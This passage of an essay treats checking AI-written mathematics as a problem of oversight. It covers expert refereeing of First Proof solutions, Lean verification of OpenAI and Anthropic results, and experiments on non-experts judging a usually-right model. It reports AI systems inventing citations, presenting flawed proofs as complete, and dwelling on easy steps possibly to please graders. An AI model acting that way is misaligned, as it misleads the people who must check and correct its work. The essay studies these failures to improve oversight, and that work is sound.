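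The editors also ruled that a correct and comprehensible solution could be rated no lower than minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations. Referees therefore often asked for minor revisions for reasons other than a mathematical error. For example, all the referees of two solutions to problem 1 did so because of missing citations. If the top two verdicts count as a pass, 17 of the 39 solutions (44%) passed, covering seven of the ten problems.

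The referees had to work quickly. Each of the 39 solutions received two or three reports, for a total of 78 to 117, or an average of roughly three or four per referee in two days. They had much less time than the weeks Castillo-Ramirez thought it could take to certify every proof in a paper, though these proofs were shorter than most papers.

Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. The contributors of Problem 6 had worked on it for four or five months, but referees needed only hours to check two AI proofs. The UCLA harness produced one for $218 and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced the other for $11, and three referees judged each proof complete. One of them warned that the UCLA proof was "quite difficult to check line-by-line" because its technical arguments were so tangled.

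### What the referees already knew

At least some of the referees knew the contributor's own solution, an advantage that a real overseer would lack. One referee of problem 4 wrote that a submission had some of the ideas in "the author's solution, but not the most novel idea". Referees of problems 1 and 6 made similar comparisons. One referee of problem 2 was apparently Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. The referee complained that a submission had cited other papers but not "mine", and the missing paper was by Schwartz.

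A referee who knows the solution to a problem can reject a proof of a false claim without finding the error in it. Problem 1 asks whether a certain kind of mathematical structure exists. It does, but the Princeton system tried to prove that it doesn't. The referees of problem 8 agreed to reject one submission "right away", partly because it was an attempt to prove a false statement.

The referees could also compare several answers to the same problem. For problem 1, the other three systems gave the opposite answer to Princeton's, so anyone who saw all four submissions would know that at least one was wrong. An overseer could cheaply make the same comparison by running several systems, although the systems may share mistakes. In the June round, three of the four used OpenAI models.

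The referees did more than compare each submission with a known solution. On problem 5, they accepted a proof by ProofCouncil that used a method the problem's contributors had not expected to work. The contributors had written beforehand that several standard methods fail because one term in the equation is too irregular. One of those methods uses *Girsanov's theorem*, which compares a random process with a simpler one. ProofCouncil proved an estimate that controls the irregular term and then used a Girsanov argument. Its proof also gave a somewhat stronger intermediate result than the contributors' own. All three referees called it essentially flawless.

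Refereeing ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8 was perhaps the closest the round came to real oversight. The answer relied on a claim that it wrongly said was in the literature. One of its citations proves only a special case, and another is irrelevant. The referees, who were specialists in the area, thought the claim was probably true and spent a long time trying to prove it. They had some ideas but found no proof, and could not tell whether anyone could fill the gap. The contributors' solution apparently did not settle the question for them, and they debated whether to ask for major revisions or reject the submission.

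### How often the referees disagreed

The editors' summaries state the referees' recommendations clearly for 24 of the 39 solutions. The referees made the same recommendation for 22 of these. They split between essentially flawless and minor revisions on one solution, and between major revisions and rejection on another (ProofCouncil's answer to problem 8). They therefore agreed in all 24 cases on whether the solution should pass.

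This agreement is impressive, but it may overstate how often specialists would agree if they worked alone. The referees were in the same building, some of them discussed the difficult cases, and some knew the same human solution. There may be more disagreement among the 15 solutions without clear recommendations. The sample is also small. Pairs of judges in the Open Proof Corpus disagreed on 9.6% of proofs, and at that rate 24 pairs would all agree about 9% of the time.

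Agreement also doesn't establish a miss rate, because nobody planted errors in the solutions and the best available answer key was the referees' own verdicts. If the panels never rejected a sound proof, then accepting 5% of the flawed ones would mean that about one of the 17 solutions that passed is flawed, and accepting 20% would mean that five or six are.

Researchers now use these verdicts to test AI verifiers. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, built a benchmark from 16 of the June proofs, in which experts had marked 24 errors. If a verifier found an error the referees had missed, the benchmark would probably count it as a false alarm, as other human answer keys would. Someone could estimate the referees' miss rate by asking specialists to recheck each false alarm.

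### A theorem with one word changed

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 5, labelled 5C in the report, contains an error that the editors thought would be "subtle for a non-expert to isolate". The problem concerns a curve that random noise keeps shaking, with an extra push wherever the curve is at height zero. The contributors asked for a proof or disproof of the claim that the curve has at most one *invariant measure*, which is a probability distribution over its shapes that stays the same as time passes.

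The argument in 5C has two main parts.

1. It finds an invariant measure, μ. This part is correct, and already known.
2. It argues that there is no other. For this it uses *absolute continuity*, which here means that any set of shapes to which μ gives probability zero also has probability zero for the moving curve. It cites a published result and says that this property holds from every starting shape.

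The published result covers only *almost every* starting shape, so it may fail on a set to which μ gives probability zero. This exception matters because a second invariant measure could be concentrated on that set.

A much simpler process shows why. A point on the line from 0 to 1 jumps to a uniformly random place on the line at each step, unless it is exactly at 0, where it stays. The uniform distribution is invariant, because a point placed uniformly at random has probability zero of being at 0. From every starting place except 0, the next position is uniformly distributed, so absolute continuity holds for almost every start. But a point that starts at 0 never leaves, so the distribution that puts the point at 0 with probability 1 is also invariant. Absolute continuity would have to hold at 0 as well to rule out this second invariant measure.

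The submission calls this property the "key point" of its argument, so a reader would know where to look, but would find it stated confidently with a reference to a real theorem. All three referees recommended rejection. Once somebody has pointed out the difference between "every" and "almost every", a non-expert could confirm it by comparing the two statements, but would need more understanding to know that it ruins the proof.

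### A theorem that does not exist

The same system's answer to problem 4, labelled 4C, has a cruder error. The problem, from Larry Guth, concerns maps from one four-dimensional box to another that do not increase the area of any surface. The task is to prove that the side lengths of the two boxes must then satisfy one of two inequalities.

Submission 4C presents a "Quoted Theorem" that is essentially the result it had to prove, and attributes the theorem to Proposition 9.1 of an earlier paper by Guth. No such statement appears in that paper. The rest of the proof is a trivial deduction from the invented theorem, and all three referees noticed the problem.

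Many students missed this kind of circular reasoning in Sommerhoff and Ufer's study, but here the circularity depends on a cited paper. A careful reader of the text alone would find no faulty step, but anyone who also looked at Guth's paper could find the problem, even if they couldn't prove anything about boxes.

The Princeton system's answer to problem 4 failed another quick test. Its first page gives two inequalities about the boxes. Scaling both boxes by a factor of c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size. One referee could therefore reject both without following the system's derivation.

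About nine of the 22 failed solutions replace an essential step with a false, irrelevant or inadequate citation. For problem 3, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a lemma to sources that do not contain it. With a slightly weaker inequality, the lemma would be a form of an open conjecture, which is probably at least as hard as the problem itself. For problem 10, the Princeton system invented a wrong definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept for the objects in question.

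These errors fall into two groups that need different validators. A non-expert or a program could check whether a cited theorem exists and whether its wording matches the claim, which would probably catch 4C and might flag 5C. Deciding whether a real theorem applies is harder. The Princeton system's answer to problem 2 used Schwartz's published theorem about paper Möbius bands, but that theorem covers maps that preserve lengths within the surface, and the maps in the problem stretch some lengths and shrink others.

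### Detail in the wrong places

The referees repeatedly complained that the AI systems explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. In one answer to problem 9, a system explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to problem 8 is mostly clear and covers easy material at length, but has only a vague paragraph at the most crucial step. That paragraph relies on standard arguments, which are not enough, and cites important works that have nothing to do with the claim.

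Human authors, by contrast, usually leave out what their readers will find easy and spend space on what is difficult. Readers have learned to expect this, so they tend to trust a strong author who skips a step. In these AI-written proofs, a short passage could mean that the system could not do the step. Readers who gave it the same trust would then accept the steps that most need checking.

The simplest explanation for the pattern is that a system writes out what it can prove and asserts the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly cited one irrelevant geometry problem, which looks like an earlier form of the same behavior. Training may also contribute. If graders reward proofs that look thorough, a model can score higher by adding detail wherever it is easy to produce.

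This pattern makes spot checks unreliable, whatever its cause. If a proof has 40 steps, one of them wrong, and a reader checks five at random, the chance of missing the error is seven in eight. The reader will then have seen five careful, correct steps and will trust the proof more. It would be better to first identify the step where the main difficulty of the theorem lies, and then see how much argument the proof gives for it. Specialists can often do this because they know why earlier attempts failed, but a non-expert may have no idea which step that is.

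At least five of the 22 failed solutions were described in their own text as partial. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 4 made progress beyond the existing literature and included a clear statement that it did not reach the main result. Such an answer is far more useful to a validator than 5C, which is presented as a complete and unconditional proof.

Sound proofs could also be hard to check. The UCLA answer to problem 7 uses "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees guessed that it meant a condition from the problem, and the proof was correct under that reading. The solutions to problems 2 and 7 have no figures, which mathematicians in those areas rely on to follow a construction. ProofCouncil's answer to problem 10 had the right approach but many unjustified computations, and one referee thought an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite it.

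Abouzaid told The FAS Current, a Harvard news site, that a main finding of the round was "how hard it is to check these solutions". The organisers changed the scoring of the next round so that a system could lose marks for giving the referees a wrong proof.

### Penalties for wrong proofs

For the third round, 30 reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October 2026. They marked five AI systems' solutions to ten new problems, each with a known proof of at most 12 pages. As First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains, they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, so a proof with poor citations no longer received the same verdict as a slightly wrong one.

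*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) uses a correctness scale from −1 to 1 and counts a solution as correct if it scores 0.5 or above.

| System | Main AI model | Correct out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| OpenAI, without a harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
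| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

First Proof (2026) reported that at least one system had solved each of the ten problems, apart from faults in citation and exposition. Citations had improved a lot since June, but the reviewers still found them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. The best system was usually right, but exposition remained weak, and about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for it.

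*From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the success rates should not be pooled with June's because both the problems and the scoring changed. Under the new rules, a wrong proof could get a negative score, while a blank answer or an openly partial result got zero for correctness. This was meant to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one.

In a simplified version of the scoring, a correct proof scores 1, a wrong one −1 and a blank 0. A proof with probability p of being correct then scores 2p − 1 on average, so submitting it is better than leaving a blank only when p is above 50%. If the penalty for a wrong proof is L, that threshold becomes L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 19 would discourage submitting any proof with less than a 95% chance of being right.

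But a penalty applies only when a referee notices the error. If referees miss a share m of flawed proofs and reject no sound ones, a flawed proof scores 2m − 1 on average under the simple scheme. Submitting a proof then raises the expected score whenever p is above (1 − 2m)/(2 − 2m). That threshold is 50% if referees never miss a flaw, 37.5% if they miss a fifth of them, and zero if they miss half. Penalties can therefore increase the share of submitted proofs that are sound when referees are good, but under this scheme they have no effect when referees miss half of all flaws.

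Siege, the Anthropic system, was the only one listed as having declined problems. It left five unanswered, which spared the reviewers between 10 and 15 reports. Three of the five solutions it submitted were correct, a lower rate than that of GPT-6 Astra, which answered all ten problems and got seven right. Five answers are too few to say much about Siege, but a system can only choose well which problems to decline if it can tell which of its own proofs are correct. Humanize, built on a model that anyone can download, had major errors in every solution it submitted, so the threat of negative scores did not stop it from wasting the reviewers' time.

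First Proof's summary of the results gives the average of each solution's scores, which can hide disagreement about whether a proof is correct. An average of 0.5 may mean that two referees both found a small fault, or that one gave full marks and the other gave zero. The solution would count as correct in either case, though in the second, one referee may have found an error that the other missed. First Proof has also posted the individual reports, so researchers could count such splits and ask the referees to resolve them.

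## Checking OpenAI's mathematical results by review and by computer

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten new AI-generated results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, most of them on problems that had been open for decades. First Proof's referees could compare each submission with a mathematician's existing solution, but no mathematician had solved these ten problems.

thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's description of the work. An internal version of its Astra model found the solutions, using computation that would have cost about $2,000 in total at the prices of an existing model. People then turned the arguments into manuscripts with the model's help, and afterwards the model wrote a Lean proof of each result. An OpenAI researcher said the company had also tried other major problems without success.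 Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, point out that OpenAI did not say how many, so outsiders cannot work out how often the model succeeds.

### Eighteen reviews of ten results

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examines 18 reviews of the manuscript, which has one chapter for each result.

| Chapter | Result | Reviews | Main reservation |
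|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on how densely equal balls can fill high-dimensional space | 2 | Reviewers did not rederive every estimate |
| 2 | Limits on the size of error-correcting codes | 2 | Some parts need more specialist checking |
| 3 | Groups that finite permutations cannot approximate | 2 | Conventions in imported results need careful matching |
| 4 | Disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | Only one review |
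| 5 | Limits on how cheaply a computer can calculate the permanent of a matrix | 3 | Novelty and credit |
| 6 | The chance of winning many quantum games at once falls exponentially | 1 | An objection, later withdrawn |
| 7 | Finding a nearly closest lattice point is hard | 2 | Some calculations are abbreviated |
| 8 | Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Incomplete verification of the analysis |
| 9 | A lower bound for multicolour Ramsey numbers | 1 | Only one review |
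| 10 | Two conjectures about graphs that avoid given patterns | 2 | One calculation needs spelling out |

The auditors sort what a review can find into four outcomes.

- *Confirmed error:* the reviewer has established a false statement, an invalid inference, a violated hypothesis or a counterexample.
- *Unresolved gap:* a necessary step lacks the justification that a reader would need to verify it.
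- *Expository omission:* a derivation is missing, but a reader can supply it without changing the claim.
- *Incomplete verification:* the reviewer did not check deeply enough to say whether the step is right or wrong.

The reviews contain no confirmed error in any of the main results, but the strength of that evidence depends on what the reviewers checked. In chapter 1, one reviewer independently calculated a central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e) or about 0.6044, and got the same answer as the manuscript. This is good evidence for the argument, because a mistake in it would often have changed the number. However, the reviewer did not claim to have rederived all the estimates. The chapter 7 reviewers reconstructed the argument and traced the exponents through it. In chapter 3, the correctness of the new proof depends heavily on whether the results it takes from the literature use the same conventions.

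The 18 documents are also not all independent, so they can't be counted as 18 separate chances to catch an error. The auditors disclose that they organised the review project, contributed to some of the reviews, including the one of chapter 6, and used generative AI in preparing the audit.

Later research also supports two of OpenAI's results. The chapter 7 result is that it is hard to find a lattice point whose distance is within a factor of n^(1/400) of the smallest possible, where n is the dimension. A paper by Song proves this for factors up to nearly n^(1/8). Since getting within a smaller factor is at least as hard, Song's theorem implies OpenAI's if the two use matching definitions. OpenAI's conclusion would then hold even if its own proof had a gap. Zhou, with help from another OpenAI model, found a separate counterexample to Connes's conjecture, but it is a single pair of groups,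 while OpenAI claims an infinite family of counterexamples.

### A false alarm and an unfinished check

The chapter 6 review at first rejected a sound step. In the chapter, two players play many rounds of a game at once, and the proof builds up a set D of these rounds. One lemma uses the condition that, if the players win every round in D, their chance of *losing* a remaining round is on average above some number δ. The players must then lose at least one of the remaining rounds with probability above δ, so adding that round to D cuts the chance of winning every round in D by more than the fraction δ.

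In the manuscript, a bar over a symbol changes its meaning from "win" to "lose". Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, so the reviewers read a condition about winning and objected that the lemma had it backwards. Their objection was plausible for the formula they read, and could support a counterexample to that formula. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

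The audit describes only this one allegation of a definite mathematical error, and it was false. If the ten results are sound, one of the 18 reviews raised a false alarm, a rate of about 6%, though with a single case the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 27%. We can't estimate a miss rate from the reviews, because nobody knows of an error they should have caught.

The episode also shows that a named error is not always easy to confirm. A second reader who tested the counterexample against the same extracted text would have wrongly confirmed it. An AI critic that works from extracted text can make the same mistake, so whoever checks its objections should use the original page.

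Chapter 8 determines how large the volume of a convex shape can be when its centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Neither review confirms an error, but one recommends minor revisions and the other major ones, because the proof compresses several steps of analysis too much for independent verification. The auditors classify the chapter as incompletely verified and warn against averaging the two recommendations. That seems right, because an average would make it look as if somebody had checked the proof and found it half convincing, when nobody has fully checked it.

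If the Lean proof is correct and its statement means what the chapter says it means, then Ehrhart's conjecture is true whether or not anyone can fill in the steps of the written proof.

### What a Lean check establishes

Some specialists already rely on Lean this way. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker form of the chapter 6 result in 2016, wrote that the new proof was presumably correct because a Lean version supposedly existed, but that it would take time to digest.

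1. Someone writes the theorem as a formal statement. The terms in it come from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, or from new definitions.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof in Lean, and the software expands it into elementary logical steps.
3. A small program called the *kernel* checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and a few standard axioms.
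4. If the kernel accepts everything, the formal statement follows from the axioms.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement says what the published theorem says. Suppose someone wants to state that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. This means that, for every number N, there is such a p larger than N. A careless version might be:

`∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime`

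The statement in the code is that for every N there is a p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. It leaves out the condition that p is larger than N, so p = 3 works for every N. Lean would accept a very short proof of this statement, but that proof would not settle whether there are infinitely many such primes.

The Xena blog gives an example of a mistake that makes a formal statement false rather than too easy to prove. It states Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The statement compiles, but no proof of it will, because it is false. People therefore tend to discover this kind of mistake when the proof fails, whereas a mistake that makes a statement too easy doesn't cause the proof to fail.

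*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that AI agents sometimes gave valid proofs of statements weaker than the intended ones. Some statements assumed facts that were supposed to be proved. Others used definitions that left out intended cases.

In a long statement, such mistakes can be hard to see. OpenAI put the statements of its ten results in separate files, which Kallel and El Louadi measured at about 56 kilobytes, against 20.6 megabytes of proofs. A reader therefore needs to inspect less than 0.3% of the code. But the files introduce 218 new definitions. The statement about Connes's conjecture alone takes 223 lines and 22 definitions, and checking it would require an expert in that field who also reads Lean. OpenAI's records list the code as "agent-reviewed", which suggests that an AI agent reviewed it.

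Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can take over this job. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would then have to check that version. Their argument, which comes from the philosopher James Fetzer, shows that nobody can *prove* that a statement means what it should. But an AI model can still read the statement and the question and give an opinion on whether they match, as a person can. Researchers could measure the model's miss rate and false rejection rate by planting wrong definitions.

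The proof can also be evidence that the definitions are right. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that no person is known to have checked carefully. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system could prove the theorem.

A dispute over chapter 4 shows how a Lean proof can limit the objections open to a critic. Within a day of the release, a critic claimed that OpenAI's groups fail a condition in Connes's conjecture. An OpenAI mathematician rebutted the critique, other readers found an apparent error in it, and some suspected that a machine had written it. Kallel and El Louadi report that the dispute was still unresolved four weeks later, but also that the formal statement includes the condition and defines it in the standard way, so the kernel had already checked that the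 groups satisfy it. An objector would have to find a fault in the definitions or in the kernel. Kallel and El Louadi think that an auditor must also examine how the proof constructs the groups, but a correct statement and a valid proof should be enough to show that such groups exist.

### When the written proof and the Lean proof differ

A Lean proof can be correct while the written proof beside it is wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When they asked ChatGPT to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

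*Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a proof that ChatGPT drafted and a program called Aristotle formalised in Lean. The researchers noticed a gap in the draft only after the Lean proof was complete. The argument needed a function that sent different inputs to different outputs, but the draft's function sent some of them to the same output. When the researchers translated the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the function with one that worked.

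Bastounis and colleagues' main example is OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. To bound a certain function and its first m derivatives, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest theorem in the Lean proof needs m + 5 because it derives its bound differently. Elsewhere, the two proofs bound the same quantity by different expressions. The researchers claim only that the Lean proof cannot confirm that the written proof is correct, not that the written proof is wrong.

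Readers who only want to know whether the main theorem is true can ignore these differences. They matter to anyone who uses an intermediate result from the paper elsewhere, because Lean may never have checked that result as the paper states it.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, because the translator has to resolve every ambiguity in the text. The result is about all possible texts, so it does not indicate how often translations of actual papers go wrong.

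### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, far more than anyone could quickly review. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that they cover 372 mathematical problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, so about 9% of them led to a published result.

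With a success rate that low, the reliability of the published solutions depends heavily on how well OpenAI filtered out the failures. If the model had proposed a solution to every problem, and OpenAI's checks had kept every sound one but let through 1% of the flawed ones, about 37 of the 372 published solutions, or 10%, would be flawed.

Lean should have caught most such flaws, but only where it checked the right theorem. The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew within a day had no Lean code. Xena counts 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For instance, one paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

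The written papers seem to have more problems than the three withdrawals suggest. Nie and colleagues ran their error-finding system, OSVerify, on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all of them that OpenAI's own models had overlooked. If the 11 were a random sample, probably at least three quarters of such preprints would contain a mistake, though a mistake in a paper does not necessarily make its theorem false. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the October papers differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways, and that most of the written versions are impenetrable.

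### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The kernel can be wrong too. In July 2026, Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in the kernel. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Paulson (2026) notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that nanoda, a second, independently written checker, also accepted the disproof. Paulson knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a kernel had missed.

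Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels, as de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that its checking method cannot accept a false theorem, assuming that standard set theory is consistent. The official kernel checked that proof, so the argument is partly circular, but a bug would now have to go undetected by several programs with different designs.

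On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a much larger proof for these tools to check, a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the AI model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there was no readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At 50 pages a day, reading one would take almost 14 years.

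The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after answering four questions that Kevin Buzzard had set out on the Xena blog.

1. *Is the formal statement right?* It was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
2. *Does the code compile?* Dozens of people compiled it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, lists 175,187 separate modules, all without errors.
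3. *Does the code prove that statement?* Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a file of its own, and two independent programs confirmed that it matched the theorem in Alpöge's code.
4. *Is the proof valid?* Several kernels accepted it. Con-leche took three and a quarter minutes.

The *zeta function* is closely connected to how the primes are distributed. According to the Lean statement, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor of the form −2(n + 1) for a natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. The formula gives exactly the known exceptions, −2, −4, −6 and so on, because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, the same convention that made the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem wrong.

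People established within a day that the theorem is true, although no one could have validated this proof by reading it. This is the clearest success for oversight across a large capability gap, but the problem was unusually well suited to checking by computer. The theorem's statement takes one line and uses definitions that many people had already examined. By contrast, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code outside Mathlib.

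### Proof as a social process

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis objected to this kind of checking in 1979. As Kallel and El Louadi summarise their argument, mathematicians come to trust a theorem because many people read its proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it. Computer-checked proofs that programs work are too long and tedious for anyone to read, so they never go through that process and should not inspire the same trust.

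The argument for checking proofs by computer starts with the unreliability of human review. Readers overlook errors even in short proofs, and one faulty step remained in the classification of finite simple groups for 40 years. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics above all for its reliability and describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations. Ordinary proofs fall well short of that standard. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) knows of no mathematician who has submitted an article whose proofs strictly follow the formal definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago.

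De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were probably right that trust in a proof depends on people, but people can check the tools that thousands of proofs share instead of reading each proof. Mathlib has more than 700 contributors, and people have another chance to notice a fault whenever a project uses one of its definitions. Programmers and AI agents also attack the kernels to find bugs. The objection still applies to the 218 definitions that came with OpenAI's ten results, because those definitions had no such history of use.

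A computer check can show that a result is true without helping people understand why. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman argues that believing a result because Lean has checked it is basically an appeal to authority. It is, but anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check in a few minutes. Avigad and colleagues care more about what mathematicians can do with a proof. They think the 13 million lines of AI-written Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem, a result nobody seriously doubted, probably have little lasting value. An overseer who only needs to know whether a claim is true loses less than a mathematician does by not understanding the proof.

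### Arguments that Lean cannot settle

Lean can check that a conclusion follows from premises, but it cannot check premises about the world. An engineer could formalise the calculation that a bridge will carry a given load, but Lean would not detect that the steel is weaker or the wind stronger than the calculation assumes. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that formal deduction usually cannot settle whether a scientific claim is valid. Physicists must also judge whether a model and its approximations suit the problem, and biologists whether the proposed mechanism fits the evidence.

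A formal proof can show that software meets its specification, but people have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. For example, if the specification requires only that a program never reveal a password, a program that reveals all other data would still meet it.

Most arguments that AI systems give people are even further from mathematics. A case for a medical treatment or an economic policy combines uncertain evidence with judgements about which studies to trust and which outcomes matter most. Someone could write the premises in Lean and check that the conclusion follows, but people who disagree about such a case usually disagree about the premises. Even if every inference is valid, a premise can be wrong, and only a reader who knows the subject is likely to notice.

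## Non-experts judging a model they know is usually right

Someone who knows nothing about a subject may still know that an AI model usually gets it right. That helps in choosing an answer, but it can also discourage checking. *Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and six colleagues, describes two experiments on people in this position. Participants answered hard two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language that very few people speak. The researchers told them that the AI model helping them was right most of the time but not always. It was right on 75% of the questions.

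### Questioning the model

In one experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. For each question, people first estimated how likely each answer was, then questioned the model, typically for about seven minutes, and revised their estimates. They could not look anything up. The instructions suggested tactics such as asking again in a fresh conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself.

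People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's original answers. Answers left at exactly 50% counted as wrong, which may explain a little of the shortfall.

| | Model right (576 answers) | Model wrong (192 answers) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| People after the conversation | about 82% | 37.5% | 71% |
| Copying the model | 100% | 0% | 75% |

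The 37.5% comes from 72 cases in which people answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the correct answer during the conversation, so there was no error left to catch. Another 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, a broken rule or no useful information. In the remaining 40, people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by asking the question in several ways. So they detected only about one in five of the model's wrong answers. Looking for contradictions would also work less well on a model that was consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

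Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer, which is a very short form of the debates other researchers have tested more fully. These participants scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the overall benefit was not statistically significant. They did significantly better on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison. Those questions were a quarter of the total, so if they account for the whole four-point difference, accuracy on them was about 16 points higher.

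The group that did not read the arguments gave better-calibrated probabilities but was worse at catching errors. The researchers attribute the better calibration to this group trusting the model more, since the model was usually right. A supervisor who chose between the two methods on calibration alone would have picked the one that missed more errors.

### The arithmetic of deference

Suppose a model is right on a share a of two-choice questions. A judge accepts its wrong answers at the miss rate m and rejects its right answers at the false rejection rate f. Rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so the judge's accuracy is

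a(1 − f) + (1 − a)(1 − m).

A judge who always agrees has an accuracy of a. To do better, a judge has to correct more answers than they spoil, which means that

(1 − m)/f > a/(1 − a).

When a model is right 75% of the time, a judge must overrule its wrong answers more than three times as often as its right ones to be more accurate than the model alone. People in the conversation experiment overruled 37.5% of the wrong answers and about 18% of the right ones, or roughly twice as often. For every 100 questions, they corrected about nine wrong answers and changed about 13 right answers to wrong ones.

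| Model accuracy | Most that a perfect judge could add | How many times as often the judge must overrule wrong answers | Accuracy with the experiment's error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25 points | 3 | 71% |
| 90% | 10 points | 9 | 78% |
| 95% | 5 points | 19 | 80% |
| 99% | 1 point | 99 | 82% |

The last column is probably too pessimistic, because people who knew that a model was right 95% of the time would overrule it less often. That would bring their accuracy closer to 95%, but they would also catch fewer of the model's errors.

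When a model is usually right, a judge's accuracy is a poor measure of how much they check its answers. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, a judge who catches two of the five errors but wrongly rejects two right answers scores 95%, the same as a judge who accepts every answer.

Experiments also get harder to run as models make fewer mistakes. Collecting 200 wrong answers takes 800 questions when the model is right 75% of the time, and 4,000 when it is right 95% of the time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) left one set of factual questions out of its main analysis because the model, GPT-5-mini, answered 98.3% of them correctly.

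### Researching a wrong answer

The other experiment in *Confirmation bias* gave people much better conditions for overseeing a model than seven minutes with a chatbot and no way to look anything up. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. The freelancers could not use other AI tools. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning for each answer, and 12 of its 48 answers were wrong.

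Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. On one item, the task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options used different verbs, and the suggested research included looking up exactly what each one meant.

The guidance did not help. People who received it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with guidance did slightly worse, and the difference was statistically significant. The difference disappeared among the 39 people in the second wave, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer, though an effect of this size could easily go undetected in a group that small.

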